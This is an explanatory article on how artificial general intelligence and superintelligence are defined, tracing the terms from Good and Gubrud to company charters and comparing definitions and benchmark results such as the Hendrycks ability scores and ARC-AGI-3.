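# How AGI and superintelligence are defined, and what their arrival would do to research and development

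## Where the terms come from and what a claim about AGI contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The many definitions of AGI differ on which people it must match, at which work and how closely. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people, or large groups of experts, across virtually all kinds of mental work. Both ideas began with a handful of researchers. They now appear in company charters, contracts and government orders, often alongside claims that AGI is here or close and will speed up science and technology.

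### Models, agents, benchmarks and compute

Narrow AI, the opposite of general AI, does one kind of task. A pocket calculator is narrow. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is general because the same model can translate a letter, explain a theorem and draft a contract. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* uses calculators and language models to distinguish the range of tasks a system can attempt from its skill at them. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first language models could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate.

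A model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Developers train it on examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the connection strengths (the "weights") when the output is wrong. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, which takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

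On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with limited human oversight. It opens files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

All of this runs on compute, the computing power that developers need to train, run and experiment on models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from compute used after the initial training, some of it while a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

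Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems with each other or with people. The scores tend to show that a system's abilities are jagged, meaning it is superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others.

Research and development (R&D) is organised work that produces new knowledge and turns it into new or better products and methods. A team that checks whether a new blood test catches more cancers is doing R&D, but a hospital that runs a standard blood test on a patient is not. This distinction matters for claims about AI because a system can take over much skilled routine work without adding to what people know how to do.

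The leading AI systems of late 2026 write working software, pass licensing exams in law and medicine, and answer doctoral-level science questions about as well as specialists. Another test, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to infer the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on this benchmark in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

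### From Good's machine to company charters

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten years later the British mathematician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

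The argument moves almost directly from a definition to a consequence. It contains no estimate of how long each round of design would take or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and most of the present dispute about an intelligence explosion concerns those two questions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Nobody can check that yet, though the most capable systems of 2026 are all neural networks.

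The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, which warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the phrase for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His criterion was whether the systems could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle, so they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

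Few people noticed the term's earlier use, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing alternative, "strong AI", implied that IBM's Deep Blue was "weak AI", which seemed an unfair name for such a strong chess player. Goertzel also had doubts about the new name, because no real intelligence is totally general.

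The book came out in the mid-2000s, and a small community that had spent the previous decade on the margins rallied around the term AGI. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI made AGI the subject of its mission, and its 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares this definition with Google's and Microsoft's and finds that they differ on whether AI has to match people or outperform them, and on whether it has to do so at all tasks or only at most. A research programme can tolerate this vagueness because its members mainly need a direction to work in. The vagueness causes more trouble when people want to know whether AGI has been achieved.

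On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) recounts, so in a US federal document "super intelligence" may now mean any AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Most scientific bodies and large technology companies still write "AI", as does the state of California.

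### The four parts of a claim

A full claim about AGI has four parts: a definition, evidence that some system meets it or will meet it, a date, and a consequence. Each can be wrong while the other three are right. A made-up but typical sentence, "AGI by 2028 will compress decades of science into years," gives only a date and a consequence.

Defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things open, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. "Human" alone might mean the best person at each task, someone picked at random, an average, or many people working together. To show how much such choices matter, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive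 tasks. The test applied six families of definition to the same facts about the systems. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, and three other families did not. A family based on economic value could not settle it without data on replaced labour, and the last rejects yes-or-no verdicts altogether. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the tally is only an illustration.

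The evidence is missing too. For a claim about 2028, it would have to be a forecast based on what systems can do now and a reason to expect them to improve far enough in time. For a claim about the present, it would be a test result, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman did not offer when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which scores on tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Scores can also depend on the harness used for the test. If the threshold for AGI had been 90% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have passed it in one harness and missed it by 27 points in the other.

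"By 2028" could mean the start of the year or the end, and a near-certainty or an even chance. Earlier forecasters were more careful, though not always right. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, and it was not. That miss counts against Good's sense of timing but does not affect the argument about machines designing machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected AI or some other technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. To keep the date from being pushed back indefinitely, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, added that it would be a surprise if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period is now close to its end. Dates also depend on how AGI is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already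 arrived with the language models of the day.

The last part of the claim, that AGI would "compress decades of science into years", could mean a doubling of speed (two decades of progress in ten years) or a tenfold increase (five decades in five years). The speaker also hasn't said which sciences would speed up, or how. AGI could arrive on schedule and drug development could still be slow, if the delay comes from waiting to see whether patients in trials get better. A system that meets no definition of AGI could also transform a single field.

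The four parts don't fit together when a speaker uses one definition for the date and another for the consequence, and this mistake is easy to miss. To use invented numbers, suppose a lenient definition, such as beating the average adult at most desk work, has a 90% chance of being met by 2028, and AI that meets it has a 10% chance of compressing decades of science into years. The whole claim then has a 9% chance of being true (0.9 × 0.1). Suppose a strict definition, such as doing everything a leading research team does, has a 20% chance of being met by 2028 and, if met, a 60% chance of producing the speed-up. The claim then has a 12% chance of being true. Anyone who takes the date from the lenient definition and the consequence from the strict one gets 54% (0.9 × 0.6), which neither definition supports. This is a real risk because many people who now say "AGI" have something closer to superintelligence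 in mind, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser.

### Why the talk is mostly about research

AGI would have many other consequences, including for jobs, war and the distribution of wealth, but research gets the most attention because it produces later technology. If AI takes over a call centre, calls get cheaper, and the gain largely stops there. If it takes over the design of batteries or medicines, the results include things nobody had before. If it takes over AI research, the results include better AI, which can then do more of the research. Good (1959) reached this conclusion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, six years before his better-known paper, writing that once machines design better machines, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over" to them.

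Gubrud's more practical reason was that a human engineer takes about 20 years to educate, whereas a trained AI system can be copied as fast as factories can make the hardware to run it. *Nanotechnology and International Security* treats people, more than materials or technology, as the limit on the scale of industry. If the same is true of laboratories, a supply of researchers that grows with the supply of chips would remove the main limit on research.

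The frontier labs now plan around this idea. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* forecasts that within a few years the speed of AI progress will depend mainly on research that AI systems do themselves. It gives no figure for how much faster progress would be. OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in the forecast, but it also sees its own staff at work, which outsiders do not.

Whether the forecast is right depends heavily on what limits research today. If the limit is a shortage of skilled people, copying their skills in software would help enormously. But an AI system would still need compute to test its ideas for better AI systems, and compute costs money and can't be copied like software.

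## How to tell which definition of AGI is meant

Many public statements about AGI don't define the term. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), for example, restates OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but a reader who wants a definition has to go back to the company's 2018 charter. Five questions help to work out what a speaker means: whom the AI has to match, at which tasks, whether in tests or in real use, how reliably and cheaply, and whether it has to learn new things.

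### Five questions that separate the definitions

The threshold for AGI can vary greatly depending on which people AI is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly the intelligence of the median human, while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, lists a much stricter definition that some forecasters use, under which AI must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice matters much more for specialised work than for tasks most adults can do, such as summarising a letter. The median adult can't read a chest X-ray, so a system could do better than that person and still be no use to a hospital.

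Definitions also differ in whether they cover paid work, all mental work, or physical work too. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. AI researchers turned the remark into a "coffee test" for AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks it as probably harder than fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation. A language model without a body fails the coffee test whatever its mental abilities. It also matters whether a definition requires "most" tasks or "all" of them. On a list of 1,000 tasks, "most" could mean as few as 501, and if AI abilities remain as uneven as they are today, the last 50 tasks could take longer to master than the first 500.

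On the question of tests or use, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when society measurably changes. These can be far apart. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but gaining users is a much smaller change than reorganising an industry. Two people could therefore agree about every existing system and still give dates for AGI decades apart, if one means that a lab has built it and the other means that the economy runs on it.

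Few definitions give a figure for reliability or cost, though either can decide whether a system is useful. If an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and all 20 steps must go right, it will finish the job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. You couldn't tell the two agents apart from one successful demonstration. A system that uses $500 of compute on a job that a person does for $50 has matched the person's ability, but few employers would pay for it.

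Some definitions of AGI require a system to learn new things, while others only require it to do many things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions partly by this difference. For example, a system might do every standard accounting task well but be unable to learn a client's unusual bookkeeping unless its developer retrains it. That system would meet the second kind of definition but not the first.

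These distinctions used to matter less. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because progress has been jagged, AI will likely meet some definitions long before others.

### Definitions based on paid work

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because AI that met it would matter to the economy however it worked internally. But "most" is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that desk work takes up 45% of working hours and earns 60% of all pay. AI that outperformed people at every desk job but no physical job would then outperform them at most work measured by pay, but at less than half measured by hours. The charter doesn't specify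 which measure to use, and it doesn't exclude physical work.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* turns the definition into a hiring test, which an AI passes if you would prefer it to a person for almost any job. Todd judged that AI clearly did not pass in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reached the same verdict on the slightly older Opus 4.5, which could not run a vending machine at a profit. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these verdicts are out of date, but the test works equally well on newer models.

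A deeper problem is that the charter's definition describes the economy as much as the AI. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes experimenting on people. They expect that society will never let AI systems do this on a large scale by themselves. If so, AI would be unable to do the researcher's job however capable it became, and no laboratory test of the AI could show whether it met the definition. What counts as valuable work also changes, because when AI makes some work cheap, people move to work that it doesn't yet do.

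In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more concrete version called the "employment test", in which AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The sample of jobs in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* includes paralegal, geographer and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so physical work counts. Nilsson measured progress by the percentage of jobs that machines can do acceptably, whereas other definitions give a yes or no.

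Nilsson also counted jobs that people are able to automate but haven't. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since a job that the law reserves for people could still count. But somebody would have to demonstrate that AI can do the job. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. An AI that passed them all would have the skills of a whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than matching one person.

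### Definitions based on the human mind

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI, defines it by comparing AI with people. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, Legg described minimal AGI as an agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg had used nearly the same words in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

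The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's two-stage test for AGI. The system first attempts a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. If it passes, teams of people with full access to the system spend months looking for weak points, and it qualifies as AGI if they find none. This second stage makes the proposal one of the few that seriously test reliability. It may be too strict for minimal AGI, because months of hostile testing would find weak points in any typical person.

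Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the bar for AGI about where Legg puts full AGI. In an interview that CMSWire published, he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, the system would have to come up with its own groundbreaking conjectures like a new Einstein, not just solve existing ones, or equal Picasso or Mozart in the arts.

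At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test of this, which The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the "Einstein Test". Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, "it's AGI", as quoted in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*.

General relativity is a hard case, as Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Einstein had very little experimental data, so he could not have reached the theory by finding patterns in observations. He could not have deduced its basic assumptions either, because deduction starts from them. Zahavy argues that a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but has no mechanism for making the leap to them. This argument is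 theoretical, and the 1911 test would be one way to check it.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Developers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data, and the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models are trained on, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data. Nearly every human would fail too. A system that passed might still lack the consistency that Hassabis found missing in February, when leading systems still sometimes got simple maths problems wrong.

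"Levels of AGI", by other DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, classifies systems by generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance can be "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the top 10% of skilled adults), "virtuoso" (the top 1%) or "superhuman" (better than everyone). A chess engine, for example, is narrow and superhuman. The paper rated the language models of the time as "Emerging AGI". It considered "Competent AGI" closest to what most people had meant by the term, as Aguilera Briones notes, and no public system had reached that level.

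The grid makes it easy to describe a system that is mediocre at many tasks or brilliant at a few. It works less well for a general system whose ability varies from task to task. If such a system is at expert level on 70 tasks out of 100, competent on 20 and emerging on 10, its overall level depends on how many tasks must reach a given level for the whole system to be rated at it.

By September 2026, DeepMind was describing AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg, Hassabis and Morris's team all use different thresholds, so a report that "DeepMind expects AGI" means little unless the reader knows who was speaking.

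### Definitions based on learning

In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for the knowledge a system starts with, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to the new tasks. He argued that this efficiency, rather than what a system can already do, is the right thing to measure. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the system that needed ten rounds is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

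The argument for measuring efficiency is that developers can produce skill at a known task by supplying enough training data, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, made a related complaint to Musser in September 2026. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better after far less reading, whereas current models are trained on the entire internet.

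Chollet's definition gives a scale but doesn't mark the point on it where AGI begins. It is also a poor guide to economic effects. A system that learned slowly but had already learned most of what office workers know could replace many of them long before it could learn a new game quickly.

### Definitions based on effects

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% a year it would double in under three. Karnofsky's definition depends on AI's effects rather than on how its abilities compare with people's, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify if it changed the world enough,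 while a machine with Einstein's abilities that nobody used would not.

Nobody can confirm that AI is transformative until the transformation is under way, which is late for anyone who wanted to prepare. Even then, growth figures might not show it. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought hardest about this expect huge changes that don't necessarily appear in economic statistics. Toner prefers to watch indicators such as energy use.

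Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" in terms of both what it can do and what people let it do. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch, and it is allowed to order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this conflates a system's capability with its power, which depends on how people choose to deploy it. They are right that arguments about risk should treat the two separately, but both matter for claims about faster research, because a system that isn't allowed to order materials or direct experiments can't run a laboratory.

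### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig based their 2023 claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can now use other software where they are weak. This is a good argument that the models are broad, but it sets no minimum level of skill, so it can't show that they are as good as people at any particular task.

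Four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) made a more demanding case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human-like design. They then grade the evidence for it at three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that frontier large language models (LLMs) had reached the expert level, and that few people reach the superhuman level. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

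The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because every healthy adult has general intelligence, including those who could not do a skilled job, while many people take "AGI" to promise something about work or science. The *Nature* argument doesn't support that promise, since it leaves speed, efficiency and profitability out of the definition and treats them as possible results of general intelligence.

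Legg also compares AI with typical people, yet said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Legg differs from Chen and colleagues largely on reliability. They don't disqualify a model for its errors, because people have false memories and biases too, but a model fails Legg's test if determined searchers can find a single weak point. Ben Goertzel, after using GPT-6 Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. Goertzel's standard is close to Legg's full AGI, which no typical person would meet.

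### The case against the term

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to drop the term "AGI" because they don't think people are general either. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that are fairly easy to write play far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

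One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do tasks that people can't do at all. Researchers could measure progress towards it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is better than an endless list of benchmarks, but "important" is as vague as "economically valuable", and somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

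Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change anyone's plans. The explosion of the first nuclear weapons, by contrast, left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the effects on the war were immediate. They don't think any level of AI capability has similar significance, and they expect industries to take decades to adopt what the labs build. Their argument is weaker for AI research than for the wider economy, because a lab can use a new system in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to an intelligence explosion but want early warning systems in case they are wrong. They also point out that AI could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.

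More evidence may not settle what counts as AGI. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that both describe and evaluate, so that competent users keep disagreeing whatever the facts are. Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit between AGI and Gallie's conditions, but the dispute over a 2023 model supports the comparison well. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in the model, the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. People can still set a threshold for a particular purpose, much as a legislature can set the age of adulthood at 18 without deciding when a person grows up.

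Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which looks like a single point from a distance but is many related points up close. In the early 2000s, when AI systems could each do only one thing, such as filter spam, "AGI" was precise enough to indicate a direction. Toner thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. The term now needs a more precise definition. Grandmaster chess once seemed to be a clear marker of progress toward AGI. In 1976, as MIRI recalls, Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine, but machines overtook the best players in the 1990s and AGI still seemed decades away in 2013.

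This is a reason to keep the term for general discussion of where AI is heading and to ask for something more exact in a forecast or a plan. Toner suggests naming the milestone that is expected to change things, such as fully automated AI R&D or AI as adaptable as people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a self-sufficient population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots it would need to keep copying itself if every human died. Nobody thinks that exists yet, so people who disagree about whether "AGI" is here can still debate the same future event.

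When a speaker names no milestone, the rest of the claim often indicates which definition is meant. Exam results and fluent conversation suggest a comparison with typical people, talk of replacing workers suggests the definition in OpenAI's charter, and a promise of new scientific theories suggests Hassabis's standard. The definition also affects what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

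The table applies the five questions to six definitions. "Open" means that the definition leaves the point unsettled.

| Definition | Compared with whom | Which tasks | Tests or use | Reliability and cost | Learning new things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, whom it must outperform; which humans is open | Most economically valuable work | Use, on a strict reading | Open, though "highly autonomous" implies little supervision | Open |
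| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | Tests, then months of searching for weak points | No weak points found; cost open | Only as far as typical people can do it |
| Hassabis's AGI | The best human minds | All cognitive abilities | Tests, such as the one with 1911 knowledge | Consistent across subjects; cost open | Yes, as one of the human abilities |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Tests | Open | Yes, as one of the tasks |
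| Chollet's measure | No fixed threshold | Tasks new to the system, within a stated scope | Tests | Amount of experience counts; money open | Yes, this is what it measures |
| Transformative AI | Nobody | Any that change the world enough | Use | Good enough to have the effect | Not required |

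## How to check an AI system against a definition

Checking whether a system is AGI takes a definition, a test that fits the definition, and that system's results. In September 2026, for example, two executives called GPT-6 Astra AGI. Many test results were available, but the executives didn't say which ones qualified the model as AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model" and "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but left users to decide whether the model met their own definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's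 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Earlier in 2026, he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", as R&D World recounts. Without a definition, nobody can tell what the remaining 20 to 30% was or whether Astra achieved it.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X. Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He had said much the same in March, but in response to a specific test, which he didn't repeat in the September post. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang thought it already could, if a viral app that soon faded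 counted, but put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This is an odd test of general intelligence, since almost every person would fail it, but anyone can check whether an AI has passed.

The AGI Society examined both statements a week after the release and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same objection to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

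The AGI Society then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which tests originality. The results for Astra came mostly from OpenAI and were uneven: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. Averaging these scores would not measure how close Astra is to AGI, because nobody chose the tests to cover human abilities evenly.

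### Scoring a model the way psychologists score people

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover human abilities evenly in *A Definition of AGI*. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this theory. The paper takes ten broad abilities from it and gives each 10 points. A system is AGI if it scores 100%, meaning it matches a well-educated adult at everything on the list.

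Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with sample questions. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each. Its questions range from what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete to the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which many well-educated adults wouldn't know. A test of on-the-spot reasoning might require a system to work out a hidden sorting rule after being told only whether each guess was right. To score on long-term memory storage, a system has to do things like recall the gist of a story or keep following a user's correction without a reminder. Testing the abilities separately exposes weaknesses that a mixed task would hide, since wide knowledge can make up for a poor memory there.

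The framework has no fixed set of questions, and assessors can add better tests as they appear. That makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two careful assessors could arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
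| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still showed nothing newer than GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57% is not an estimate of what the models of late 2026 can do.

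The total also depends on the averaging rule. Hendrycks and colleagues use an ordinary average, which lets a strength in one ability offset a weakness in another. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage would score 90%, which seems close to AGI, even though it would remember nothing from the day before. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. By that rule, this system and GPT-5 both score 0%.

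A drawback of the geometric mean is that a small change in one very low score can change it greatly. If GPT-5 had earned just one point out of ten for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 49%. Both averages reach 100% only when a system scores 100% on everything, so the choice between them doesn't affect which systems pass. It does affect statements such as "GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI", for which the ten separate scores are a better guide than either average.

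The equal weights are also debatable, since they make speed count for as much as reasoning. And a high score would not settle arguments about jobs, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure mental abilities, not to predict what AI will automate.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns something new, which François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should capture. The system plays unfamiliar turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. It has to find out what each action does by trying it, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan a route. The games require only very basic knowledge, so training on vast amounts of internet text should help little.

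The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. In the more favourable of two harnesses, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. In spring 2026, only months earlier, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

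The two harnesses behind Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can keep notes it writes to itself but loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The provider adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

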